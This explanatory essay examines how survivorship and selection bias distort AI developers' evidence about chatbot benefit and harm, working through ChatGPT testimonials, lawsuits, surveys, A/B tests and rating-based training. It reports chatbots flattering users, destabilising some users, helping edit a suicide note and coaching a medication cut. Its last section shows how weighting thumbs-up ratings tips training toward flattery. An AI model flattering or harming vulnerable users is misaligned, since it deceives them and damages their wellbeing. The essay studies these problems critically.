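# Testimonials and survivorship bias in how AI developers judge real-world benefit and harm

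## How selection distorts reports of benefit and harm

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain available to observe. It matters to AI developers because much of what they know about their products' effects comes from users who stayed, wrote in, answered a survey or hired a lawyer. A testimonial, meaning a user's own account of how a product helped, reaches the company only if the user is alive, still cares and takes the trouble to write. Different factors determine which complaints reach it. If the users whose reports reach a developer differ from those whose reports don't, the mix of good and bad reports it receives can be very unlike the mix of good and bad effects among its users.

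People report both serious harm and great benefit from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In one lawsuit, a family alleges that it coached a woman to cut back her epilepsy medication before she died (Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). In another, the plaintiffs allege that it stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025 (Dupré, 2026, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about users who begged for an older, more flattering version of the chatbot because nobody else in their lives had ever supported them, according to Windows Central. Suppose OpenAI also receives a letter from a man who writes that ChatGPT talked him out of suicide. What can OpenAI infer from his letter and from the lawsuits?

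Rather little, until someone specifies the claim that the report is supposed to support. Four kinds of claim get run together here:

- An *existence claim*: the effect has happened at least once.
- A *frequency claim*: the outcome occurs this often among users. It needs a denominator, which is the number of people or uses among which the reported cases arose.
- A *causal claim*: the product brought about the outcome. It needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the product.
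- A *net claim*: total benefit exceeds total harm, or the reverse. It needs frequencies and causes on both sides, and also some way of weighing a rescue against a death, or a death against a great many small conveniences.

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, leaving hundreds of pages of conversations with ChatGPT. Giacomazzo recounts in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* how her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, discovered from them that the chatbot had helped to edit her suicide note. The conversations establish the existence claim that a chatbot helped a user in this way, but not the causal claim that it contributed to her death. Rottenberg was hiding much of her distress from family, friends and her therapist, and one can argue either that the chatbot took the place of a person who would have stepped in, or that she would have confided in nobody.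 When *Vanity Fair* raised her death with Altman, he answered that people clearly think there is a good version of turning to AI in distress, and that there are clearly bad versions too, according to TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026). Both of these existence claims are plausible, but they don't establish how often each version occurs or whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

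A single case is enough to justify some decisions. One authentic conversation in which a chatbot edits a suicide note justifies fixing the chatbot, however rare such conversations are. But one authentic rescue does not justify advertising that the product helps people in crisis, because readers will take that as a claim about how often it helps. A pattern in unsolicited reports of suspected harm can justify investigation without establishing cause or frequency. Drug regulators call such reports *spontaneous reports* and such a pattern a *signal*.

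### The pictures in the temple

Cicero tells a story about Diagoras the atheist. Someone showed him the pictures that shipwreck survivors had hung in a temple, and he asked where the pictures were of the people who had drowned. Francis Bacon retold the story in the *Novum Organum*. The James Lind Library, which prints the passage in translation, points out that Bacon's Diagoras asks about people who perished after they had called on the gods, while Cicero's asks only about people who perished at sea.

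The pictures record sailors who prayed and lived. Bacon adds those who prayed and drowned, and counting both groups would show how often sailors who prayed survived. To credit the gods, one would also need the survival rate among sailors who did not pray, which neither version of the story includes.

Two filters determine whose pictures hang on the temple wall in Bacon's story of shipwreck survivors. Drowning removes some people before anyone can ask them anything, and only some survivors commission a picture. The second filter is *self-selection*, in which people decide for themselves whether to report, answer or take part, for reasons linked to what happened to them. Bacon was mostly worried about a third problem, the mind's habit of disregarding contrary cases that are in plain view. A developer could overcome that habit and read every letter fairly but still get the wrong answer, because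 people who were unable to write are missing from the sample.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship*, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, measures survivorship bias in 2,071 share funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end of that period, 725 of the funds had disappeared, mostly through mergers and liquidations, and they had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Counting only the surviving funds therefore overstated average performance, by 0.07% a year in one-year samples and about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years.

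The bias grows with the length of the record because funds tend to close after several poor years taken together. Last year's return has been screened by only one round of closures, while a return from ten years ago has been screened by every round whose window included it, so a longer record holds a larger share of thoroughly screened years. If chatbot users also leave after a run of bad experiences, a study of long-standing users would overstate the product's benefits more the further back it reached.

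### From true odds to observed odds

Suppose a product greatly helps $B$ of its users and seriously harms $H$ others. Let $r_B$ be the *reporting rate* among the helped, meaning the share of them who write to the company about it, and let $r_H$ be the reporting rate among the harmed. The company should expect $B\,r_B$ letters of praise and $H\,r_H$ complaints. Divide one by the other:

$$\frac{\text{praise}}{\text{complaints}} = \frac{B}{H} \times \frac{r_B}{r_H}$$

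The observed ratio of praise to complaints equals the true ratio of users helped to users harmed, multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which the two groups report. Ten times as many users send ten times as many letters, but the ratio of reporting rates stays the same, so a larger user base does not reduce the distortion.

Suppose a product has 1,000,000 users, and it greatly helps 20,000 of them, seriously harms another 20,000, and has no dramatic effect on the other 960,000. If 5% of those it helped and 0.5% of those it harmed write to the company, the company receives 1,000 letters of praise and 100 complaints. Praise outnumbers complaints ten to one, even though the product helped and harmed equal numbers of people.

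Whether a tenfold gap in reporting rates is realistic depends on the product and the harm, but one could plausibly arise. A grateful user knows which product helped, whereas a harmed user may be dead, ill or ashamed, or may not connect the harm with the product. Even doctors leave many suspected drug reactions unreported. Rottenberg's case reached the public because a professional writer came across the conversations.

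Now let half of the harmed users quit before the company surveys its current users. The survey population contains 20,000 helped users and 10,000 harmed ones. Even if every single person answers truthfully, the survey shows two to one in favour of the product. If instead the old reporting rates apply to the survey as well, 1,000 helped users and 50 harmed users answer, which is twenty to one. The formula needs one more factor to cover this, the ratio of the shares still present, $s_B$ and $s_H$:

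$$\frac{\text{praise}}{\text{complaints}} = \frac{B}{H} \times \frac{s_B}{s_H} \times \frac{r_B}{r_H} = 1 \times \frac{1}{0.5} \times \frac{0.05}{0.005} = 20$$

| What the company looks at | Greatly helped | Seriously harmed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used the product | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Unasked letters, before anyone leaves | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Current users, all of whom answer | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 to 1 |
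| Current users, 5% and 0.5% of whom answer | 1,000 | 50 | 20 to 1 |

A company that sees only the letters and complaints it receives can't work out how many people it helped or harmed unless it knows what share of each group writes in. Suppose it has 1,000 thank-you letters and 100 complaints, and somehow knows that 5% of the people it greatly helped write in, so it greatly helped 20,000 people. If 5% of the people it harmed also write in, it harmed 2,000, and the product looks very good. If only 0.5% do, it harmed 20,000. If only 0.05% do, it harmed 200,000, or ten people for each one it helped.

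The formula also assumes that the company can tell praise from harm, which it may not always be able to do. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them better than any person ever had and was helping them unlock cosmic secrets. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes those emails as among the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users. Anyone sorting the emails by tone would have counted them as praise. If 100 of the 1,000 letters of praise in the example came from users in that state, the correct count would be 900 to 200, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 4.5 even before accounting for reporting rates.

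### Why large numbers of letters carry little information

OpenAI passed one billion active users in 2026, as CTV News reported, and in September the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the figure at 1.2 billion a week. Suppose that ChatGPT does something dramatically good for one user in 100,000, and that 1% of those people write to the company about it:

$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = 120$$

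A hundred and twenty letters about changed lives would move anyone who read them, but one would expect that many even from a product that had no such effect on 99.999% of its users.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. It gives the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{net good} \mid E)}{P(\text{net bad} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{net good})}{P(\text{net bad})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{net good})}{P(E \mid \text{net bad})}$$

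The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Evidence shifts opinion only to the extent that this ratio differs from 1. Suppose ChatGPT greatly helps 12,000 people, but we don't know whether it seriously harms 1,200 or 120,000. If 1% of the people it helps write to the company, the company should expect 120 letters from them under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who began at even odds should still be at even odds after reading every letter. A claim about net benefit requires estimates of both how many people the product helps and how many it harms, and letters of praise are evidence only of the first.

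When a product has many users, the mere arrival of moving letters is weak evidence even that it helps people often. Suppose the product greatly helps either one user in 100,000 or one in ten, and 1% of those helped write a letter. In a pilot with 1,000 users, the expected number of letters is 0.0001 if the benefit is rare and one if it is common. The chance of receiving at least one letter is about 0.01% in the first case and 63% in the second, so receiving one multiplies the odds that the benefit is common by roughly 6,300. With 1.2 billion users, at least one letter is practically certain in both cases, so receiving one leaves the odds practically unchanged.

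The company can use the number of letters to tell the two hypotheses apart only if it knows the reporting rate. It would then expect 120 letters under one hypothesis and 1.2 million under the other. If it doesn't know the rate, the count determines only the product of the benefit rate and the reporting rate. For example, 120 letters fit equally well with a benefit to one user in 100,000 if 1% of those who benefit write, to one in 1,000 if 0.01% write, or to one in a million if 10% write.

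The same arithmetic applies to tragedies. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's observation that about 15,000 people worldwide take their own lives each week, and that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, roughly 1,500 may have talked to it and still died. That figure is a tenth of the total, as one would expect if the chatbot had no effect on suicide and its users were at average risk, so it doesn't measure harm done or help withheld. It does give a rough size for one group that can never provide testimonials. It also means that, at this scale, some families will find distressing conversations on a dead relative's phone even if the product is harmless on average. The contents of those conversations can still prove that the chatbot behaved badly, but the number of families who come forward is poor evidence of how often it does.

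### Distortion in the other direction

Under the same formula, selective reporting can also make a product look worse than it is. If the reporting rates in the worked example are swapped, so that 5% of the people harmed complain and 0.5% of those helped write in praise, the company receives 1,000 complaints and 100 letters of praise, even though the product still helps as many people as it harms. This seems the more natural pattern when harms are visible and give the victim someone to blame, and when benefits are modest, since few people write to thank a company for software that worked.

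Publicity can also increase reports without any increase in harm, an effect called *stimulated reporting*. After a widely covered lawsuit, people may connect their trouble with a chatbot for the first time and report it. If the reporting rate among harmed people doubles from 0.5% to 1%, complaints rise from 100 to 200 even though the number of people harmed stays the same.

Who stops using a product can also make it look better or worse than it is. Someone who relied on a chatbot during a difficult period may stop using it after recovering. Suppose a chatbot helped 20,000 users and harmed another 20,000. If half of the helped users leave because they recovered and all of the harmed users stay, a survey of every current user would find 10,000 helped and 20,000 harmed, making harm look twice as common as benefit.

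Adding missing cases back into the record can also overcorrect. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, observed that funds close after bad luck as well as after bad management. An unlucky fund's record ends at a low point, before later years can offset the bad luck, while a lucky fund stays open and its average return moves back towards its real quality. From 2,599 funds, he estimated that the average fund's true alpha, its return beyond what exposure to the market explains, was 0.05% a year. Estimates from the data, with all the dead funds included, averaged −0.71%. The gap is about as large as the ordinary survivorship bias that including dead funds was meant to remove.

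Linnainmaa finds that this bias distorts estimates of managers' skill but not estimates of the returns available to investors. A similar distinction applies to user complaints. If a user quits after one unusually bad week, her complaint accurately describes what happened to her and belongs in any count of harm, but it is a worse guide to how she would have fared with the product over the following year.

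### When correction is possible

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked for the American military during the Second World War, faced a selection problem that he could partly solve. In the popular version, he examines the bullet holes in returning bombers and tells the generals to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there never came back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armour in Wald's memoranda, although a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. The memoranda, reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, describe how to estimate a plane's vulnerability from the damage to planes that returned.

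In one of his hypothetical examples 400 planes go out and 359 return, carrying 202 hits between them. The engines make up 27% of the planes' area but account for only 19% of the hits on returning planes. The fuselage has 35% of the area and 39% of the hits. From the numbers of planes that came home with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, Wald works out that a plane survives a single hit 85% of the time on average. The chance of surviving a hit on a particular part is then the part's share of observed hits, divided by its share of the area, times that average:

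$$q_{\text{engines}} = \frac{0.193}{0.269} \times 0.85 = 0.61 \qquad q_{\text{fuselage}} = \frac{0.386}{0.346} \times 0.85 = 0.95$$

A single hit brings a plane down 39% of the time if it strikes the engines and 5% of the time if it strikes the fuselage.

This is the odds formula again, with getting home in the role of writing a letter. The observed odds of engine hits to fuselage hits are 39 to 78, or 0.50. The true odds, going by area, are 35 to 45, or 0.78. The ratio of the survival rates is 0.61 to 0.95, or 0.64, and 0.78 times 0.64 is 0.50. Wald could solve for the survival rates because he had the other terms. He knew how many planes had set out, and he was willing to assume that hits land on each part in proportion to its area. (He also assumed that enemy fire accounted for every loss, and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane.)

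A developer usually knows how many accounts people have opened, which corresponds to the number of planes. It has nothing that corresponds to the planes' area, because it has no source for the share of a chatbot's strong effects that are good before selection determines which ones are reported.

When Wald could not assume where the hits fell, he treated every other part of the plane as invulnerable. This attributes all the losses to hits on the part in question and gives a lower bound on the plane's chance of surviving a hit there. An inbox gives similar lower bounds, which are valid but weak. A hundred genuine complaints prove that at least 100 users were harmed, and 1,000 genuine letters prove that at least 1,000 were helped, but they prove nothing about the remaining 998,900 users.

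It is better to measure what Wald had to assume, by choosing people first and then finding out what happened to them. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) did this for mutual funds in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*. They followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976, and if a fund merged into another, they calculated its returns through the merger. A company could draw 10,000 accounts at random from the million in the worked example, including lapsed accounts, and trace their owners. It should find about 200 people who were greatly helped and about 200 who were seriously harmed. That scales up to about 20,000 harmed users, so the 100 complaints represent a reporting rate of about 0.5%, which the company could not have calculated from the complaints alone. It could keep using that rate to interpret new complaints until publicity or a change in the product shifted it.

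If many people in the sample cannot be found, the remaining option is to model who goes missing and adjust for it. The adjustment is only as good as that model. Carhart and colleagues tried a standard method, the Heckman two-step correction, on the funds they studied and concluded that errors in the model of survival may be a serious concern.

Researchers cannot follow up with users who have died. Reiley has urged OpenAI to let researchers study those users' conversations, but according to TMZ, Altman thinks the company should not hand over private data from people's hardest moments without their consent. The conversations would show what the chatbot wrote to people who later killed themselves, which no survey can. To find out how many of them would have lived without the chatbot, researchers would still need to compare them with people in similar distress who never used one.

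## Success stories that users send and developers repeat

Usually only one person at an AI company reads a grateful letter from a user. The letter affects what the company does or what the public hears only if that person passes it on, and each person who passes letters on chooses which ones to repeat and which details to keep. A story that an executive tells at a launch event has therefore been filtered more than the letters in the inbox.

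Executives have plenty of stories to choose from. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) reports that accounts of ChatGPT giving lifesaving medical advice are appearing online more and more often. This may be because the chatbot has become better at medicine, because more people are using it, or because each published account prompts others to write their own.

The best story also tends to improve as the number of users grows. Suppose the benefit users get from a product follows a bell curve. The luckiest of 1,000 users will typically do about three standard deviations better than the average user, and the luckiest of 1.2 billion about six. If a change to the product made every user worse off by half a standard deviation, the best story out of 1.2 billion would fall from about 6 to about 5.5 standard deviations above the original average, and an audience hearing it could not tell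 that users were worse off.

### From a patient to a launch event

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and promoted it as its most useful model for healthcare. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare* describes a cancer patient who spoke at the launch. An earlier version of ChatGPT had explained her biopsy result, which showed advanced carcinoma, in plain language. It had also helped her decide whether to have radiation when her doctors disagreed. She had been testing GPT-5 and found it faster and more nuanced.

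She is the best authority on whether she understood her biopsy better, so that part of her account is good evidence. It is much harder to know whether she made a better decision about radiation, since doctors who had examined her disagreed about it. Both experiences were with an older model than the one OpenAI was launching.

Her husband works at OpenAI, as MIT Technology Review noted in *What you may have missed about GPT-5* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's account left this out, although under American rules on advertising testimonials, advertisers should generally disclose such ties. The tie gave her a reason to be favourable and probably got her better help than most patients get. But the families of OpenAI's staff are a tiny group compared with its users, and a strong story found in a tiny group is better evidence that such stories are common than one found among hundreds of millions of people.

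MIT Technology Review criticized OpenAI for using evidence that AI helps doctors, including a study in Kenyan clinics, to suggest that people with no medical training should ask AI about their own health. The patient on stage had several doctors, but many of these people might never check the answer with one.

Five months later, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told a story of her own while introducing ChatGPT Health, a part of the chatbot that connects to users' medical records. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Simo had been in hospital with a kidney stone and developed an infection. A junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it against her medical history in ChatGPT, which warned that the drug could reactivate a life-threatening infection she had suffered years before. The doctor was relieved that Simo spoke up, and explained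 that she had only a few minutes per patient and that the records made such risks hard to see.

This testimonial is stronger than most because, by Simo's account, a doctor agreed with the warning on the spot. But we don't know what would have happened without the warning. A pharmacist might have caught the prescription, Simo might have remembered the old infection herself, or the drug might have done her no harm.

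Simo added that she had heard many stories like hers. This moves from claiming that such cases exist towards claiming that they are common, and it depends on who tells stories to the head of applications at OpenAI. Some readers replied to her post about the launch with their own stories. One had cancer that was misdiagnosed for a year and a half, and now uses AI instead of doctors, which may be as much a risk as a benefit. Another thought that such a tool might have saved a loved one, who never had it. A third reader asked how anyone could trust their health to a model that hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact.

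### The dog's vaccine and the one-person company

Sam Altman said in a 2026 podcast interview with Laurie Segall, *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*, that his coolest meeting of the week had been with a man who was not an expert and had used ChatGPT to make a custom mRNA vaccine for his dog's cancer. TechRadar's *A guy who was not an expert...used ChatGPT* identifies the man as Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur, and the dog as Rosie.

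Conyngham had no medical background, but he had been a director of Australia's Data Science and AI Association, according to Fortune (2026). He worked out a plan with ChatGPT and paid the University of New South Wales to sequence Rosie's DNA. He used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to look for targets. Pall Thordarson, who directs the university's RNA Institute, then developed the vaccine from Conyngham's data. Conyngham says he used Grok, a rival chatbot, for the final design.

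He also says that Rosie's cancer shrank by about 75%. Nobody knows whether the vaccine was responsible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer story* (2026) reports an objection from Egan Peltan, a biotech founder with a doctorate in chemical biology, that Rosie was receiving a PD-1 inhibitor at the same time. This approved drug helps the immune system recognise cancer cells, and The Decoder considers it the most likely reason for her improvement. According to Conyngham, a chatbot had pointed him to the PD-1 inhibitor too, so even if the vaccine did nothing, AI may have helped Rosie in a different way from the one Altman described.

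Altman had already shared the story on X in a post with 1.3 million views, suggesting that it should be a company. Conyngham announced one in August. Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026) opens with Rosie's prognosis and her owner's refusal to accept it. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026), Conyngham wrote that chemotherapy and immunotherapy had failed, and that several of Rosie's tumours shrank after he designed the vaccine. If the immunotherapy that failed was the PD-1 inhibitor, Peltan's objection is much weaker. Comparing the dates of each treatment with measurements of each tumour would help to settle this.

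Rosie has since died. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), blamed her death on the time it took to make her next dose, not on the vaccine failing. That may be right, but it means her shrinking tumours count as evidence for the vaccine while her death doesn't count against it. According to the same report, in 2024 a vet gave Rosie a few months to live, and she had her first injection in December 2025. She had outlived the forecast before the vaccine could have helped her, so the forecast is a poor guide to how long she would have lived without the vaccine.

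PYMNTS reports that Gamgee is now running clinical trials in Australia. If those trials include similar dogs that don't get the vaccine, they can show whether the vaccine helps, which Rosie's case left open.

In the same interview, Altman said he believed that someone had already built a billion-dollar company alone, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. He did not name the founder and said he had not reviewed the financials, so outsiders can't check the claim. Even if it is true, it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can expect, because Altman described the founder as one of the top Codex users of all time. OpenAI has since hired the founder.

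Medvi, a two-employee business that acts as a middleman for weight-loss drugs, shows what a review of such a company might find. Altman had predicted in 2024 that AI would make a one-person, billion-dollar business possible. When the New York Times profiled Medvi, he told the paper that he had won a bet about when such a company would appear, according to Moneywise. He also said that he would like to meet the founder, so this is presumably not the company from the podcast. Buntz (2026) points out in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that the FDA, the American drug regulator, had already sent Medvi a warning. Moneywise adds that the company faced a class action and allegations of misleading advertisements and deepfake images. A company's sales show that its founder did well out of AI, but they don't measure the effect on its customers.

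In September, Altman told a more modest story in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). A man had used GPT-5.6 to write software for a small corner of an industry and had sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. This is easy to believe, and if each customer pays that much, he takes in about $25,000 a month. But Altman also said that anyone who wants a company now has genius-level employees in every field. Judging that claim would also require hearing from people who built software with GPT-5.6 and sold none of it, and they have less reason to contact Altman.

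### The blocked artery

Quartz tells the story of Alex P., a writer in his mid-40s. A scan for calcium in his heart's arteries had shown a moderate risk of heart disease, and his doctors prescribed statins. Nearly all the calcium appeared to be in one artery, the left anterior descending, where blockages are often fatal. His doctors told him not to read too much into that, because the test doesn't work that way. But when he asked ChatGPT, it answered that such a concentration at his age could indicate serious risk.

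Alex spent months pressing several doctors before he got a CT scan. It showed a 95% blockage in that artery, and a few days later he got a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. His doctors called it a fluke. Alex told Quartz that he might have been "saved by a hallucination" and that he has no idea what the truth is.

Alex's account is good evidence that a chatbot warned a man about a dangerous blockage that he turned out to have. To support the causal claim that ChatGPT saved his life, one would need to know:

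1. *What ChatGPT wrote.* Quartz describes a warning about risk, not advice to get a scan. The full conversation would show how firm the warning was, and whether Alex's wording invited it.
2. *Whether the answer changed what he did.* He was worried before he asked. Quartz credits the chatbot with giving him the confidence to push back, but a worried man with health insurance might have pushed anyway.
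3. *Whether his pushing produced the scan.* One of his doctors might have ordered it later as part of ordinary follow-up.
4. *Whether the stent prevented his death.* This depends on how he would have fared on statins alone, and on whether symptoms would have sent him to hospital in time.

Someone who is 80% confident of each of the last three steps, given the ones before it, should be about 51% confident that all three hold.

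These questions leave out whether ChatGPT's reasoning was sound. A false belief can send someone to a doctor who finds a real disease, so ChatGPT could have saved Alex's life even if it had no skill at reading calcium scores. But whether it can be relied on to help the next patient depends on that skill.

Suppose that 100,000 people with moderate scores ask a chatbot about them, and that 2,000 of them have a dangerous blockage. A chatbot that warned one person in ten at random would warn 200 of the 2,000. All 200 could honestly tell a story like Alex's if they then got a scan. The chatbot would also alarm 9,800 people without a dangerous blockage and fail to warn 1,800 people with one. A skilled chatbot would produce more stories like Alex's from the same group, but a single story could come from either chatbot.

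Luck of this kind is a real possibility, at least with older models. The University of Washington's *AI inconsistently assesses cardiac risk from chest pain* describes a study in which researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the same data on simulated patients with chest pain five times and asked it to score their cardiac risk. When the data covered 44 variables, a majority of the five scores agreed only 56% of the time. Newer models may well be more consistent. If Alex kept his conversation and the model he used is still available, someone could ask it his question a hundred times, then another hundred times with the calcium described as spread evenly across his arteries. Warnings that appeared mostly in the first set would show that the model was responding to the pattern rather than warning at random. Researchers would need data from real patients to show whether the pattern deserves a warning.

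### How protests brought back GPT-4o

Users' stories can also change a product directly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew its older models without warning, including GPT-4o, which some users had become attached to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them with anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. GPT-5 came out on a Thursday, and by Sunday Altman had said GPT-4o would return.

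ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 10,000 upvotes amount to roughly one user in 70,000. Even a small share of users protesting could give OpenAI a good reason to reverse its decision, because suddenly withdrawing something people depend on can hurt them, and they are well placed to report that. Platformer argues on these grounds that AI companies should give users several months' notice.

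The protests are much weaker evidence that GPT-4o was good for the people who used it. Harmed users who had already left had no reason to object to its removal. Users who had come to depend on it in an unhealthy way had as much reason to object as users it had helped.

Altman drew a similar distinction in a post about the episode, quoted in PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says some folk are using AI in 'self-destructive ways'*. He wrote that OpenAI will be proud if people get good advice and their satisfaction with life rises over years, even if they rely on ChatGPT a lot. He considered it bad if people think they feel better after talking to it but are unknowingly drifting from their longer-term well-being. Thank-you letters would not distinguish the two groups, because users in both would believe ChatGPT had helped them.

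He also wrote that many people use ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, and that a lot of them already get value from it, while a small percentage of users can't keep a clear line between reality and fiction. He gave no figures for either group in the passages that PC Gamer quotes. With 700 million weekly users, even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

Altman wrote that society and OpenAI have to work out how to make this use of AI "a big net positive", which he presented as a goal rather than something OpenAI had already measured. He thought the chances were good, partly because the company has better tools for measuring how it is doing than earlier technologies had. For example, ChatGPT can ask users about their short-term and long-term goals. Such questions would reach far more people than ever write letters, but they would miss everyone who had stopped using the product. They would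 also rely on users' own judgement of whether they were better off, which Altman worried they might get wrong.

### What a single case can prove

Doctors take some anecdotes seriously. Aronson (2020), in *When I Use a Word . . . Anecdata*, observes that people usually rank anecdotes as the lowest form of evidence, but argues that there are important reasons to publish them, at least when they describe drug reactions.

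One reason to collect success stories is that a single case can prove that something is possible. The Decoder suggests that the real lesson of Rosie's case may be how far AI took a man with no medical training, regardless of what the vaccine did. Peltan disagrees, saying all of it could have been done without ChatGPT. Anecdotes also reveal uses that a company might not think to ask about in a survey. Quartz describes patients who photograph the screens in their doctor's office, collect the printouts, and go home to consult a chatbot, which they regard as the real appointment.

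Sometimes an anecdote can even establish cause without any further study. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction for which one well-documented report can be enough:

- The drug or a product of it forms the lesion, as when a kidney stone consists mainly of the drug triamterene.
- The injury has a location or pattern that only the drug explains, such as mouth ulcers where someone has applied aspirin.
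- A test reproduces the reaction. For a suspected light allergy, doctors can put the drug on some patches of skin and an inactive substance on others, and expose only some of the patches to light.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product.

Chat logs can sometimes provide this kind of proof. Sophie Rottenberg's logs showed that a chatbot helped edit her suicide note, but they did not establish what caused her death.

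Benefits are harder to prove in this way, because many of the most important ones are events that didn't happen. A laboratory can test a kidney stone, but if ChatGPT spared Simo a second infection, there is nothing to test. A benefit is easier to prove when it leaves a product behind. The man who sold software to 50 people can show the program, and he could use his logs to show how much of it GPT-5.6 wrote.

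Aronson and Hauben also discuss rechallenge, in which a patient stops taking a drug and then takes it again to see whether the reaction comes back. The result is more convincing if the patient doesn't know which dose is real. The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o was a crude, unblinded version of this. If a user's mood sank when the model disappeared and recovered when it came back, GPT-4o probably had something to do with both changes. But people dependent on a drug also feel worse without it and better when they get it back, so the pattern is consistent with either help or dependence.

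Aronson and Hauben say that even when a single case proves cause, researchers still need independent data to measure the size of the risk. Researchers also need independent data to measure the size of a benefit.

### Whether the staff are a selected group

The employees who decide which stories to pass on may themselves be a selected group. People who doubt that their company does more good than harm have an extra reason to leave. If they leave more often, those who remain will on average be more likely to believe a grateful letter and repeat it. This inference rests on a plausible motive and a few public departures, and no one appears to have measured the effect.

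Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged others to leave too.

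A modest difference in departure rates can shift the balance of opinion in a company within a few years. Suppose half of a company's staff are doubters, 20% of the doubters and 10% of everyone else leave each year, and the company hires nobody. After three years, doubters make up 41% of the remaining staff. Hiring could speed up this decline if the company recruits enthusiasts, as OpenAI did with the founder in Altman's story, or slow it down if new staff have doubts.

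There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this idea. Coxon's warning was about AI causing human extinction, and someone can fear that while believing that chatbots help most of their users today. Some worried people also stay. According to the same newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A company could test the idea by asking all its employees each year how many users in a thousand they think the product helps and how many it harms. It could then compare the answers of those who later left with those of employees who stayed.

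## Ratings, trial launches and interviews with current users

AI companies can gather feedback without waiting for users to send them stories. They can put rating buttons under every answer, try out a new model on some users before releasing it to everyone, and interview thousands of users. They use some of the results directly in training. But like the questions about goals that Altman described, these methods rely on users' own judgement and mostly miss people who have quit.

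### How ratings enter training and release decisions

Every response on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, ends with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Pressing either one shares the conversation with the company, as Anthropic explains in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses similar ratings from ChatGPT.

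Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two responses users prefer when they see both, and how much people use each model. Because users are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the model. Unlike a thank-you letter, the test shows what would have happened without the new model, but only for the outcomes that the company records. A company that records a few days of ratings can learn whether a new model makes people press thumbs-up more often, but not whether the model is good for them over a year.

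The ratings can mislead even about satisfaction, since users choose whether to rate. Suppose each model has 10,000 users, of whom 6,000 are satisfied and 4,000 are not. If 2% of each group rate the old model, it gets 120 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, or 60% approval. The new model satisfies no more people, but its warmer tone leads 3% of the satisfied users to rate it. Thumbs-down stay at 80, so approval rises to 180 out of 260, or 69%.

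OpenAI has also used ratings in training. It first trains a model to imitate good responses, then has it write responses to prompts and scores them with several reward signals. These cover matters such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. In a simple version, a response's score is

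$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,M + w\,T$$

where $M$ is the company's main signal, $T$ is a prediction of users' thumbs, and $w$ is the weight on thumbs. Say a frank response gets 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.8. The frank response then scores $0.7 - 0.2w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.2w$, so flattery wins as soon as $w$ passes 0.25. At a weight of 20% training favours frankness, and at 30% it favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers the frank response.

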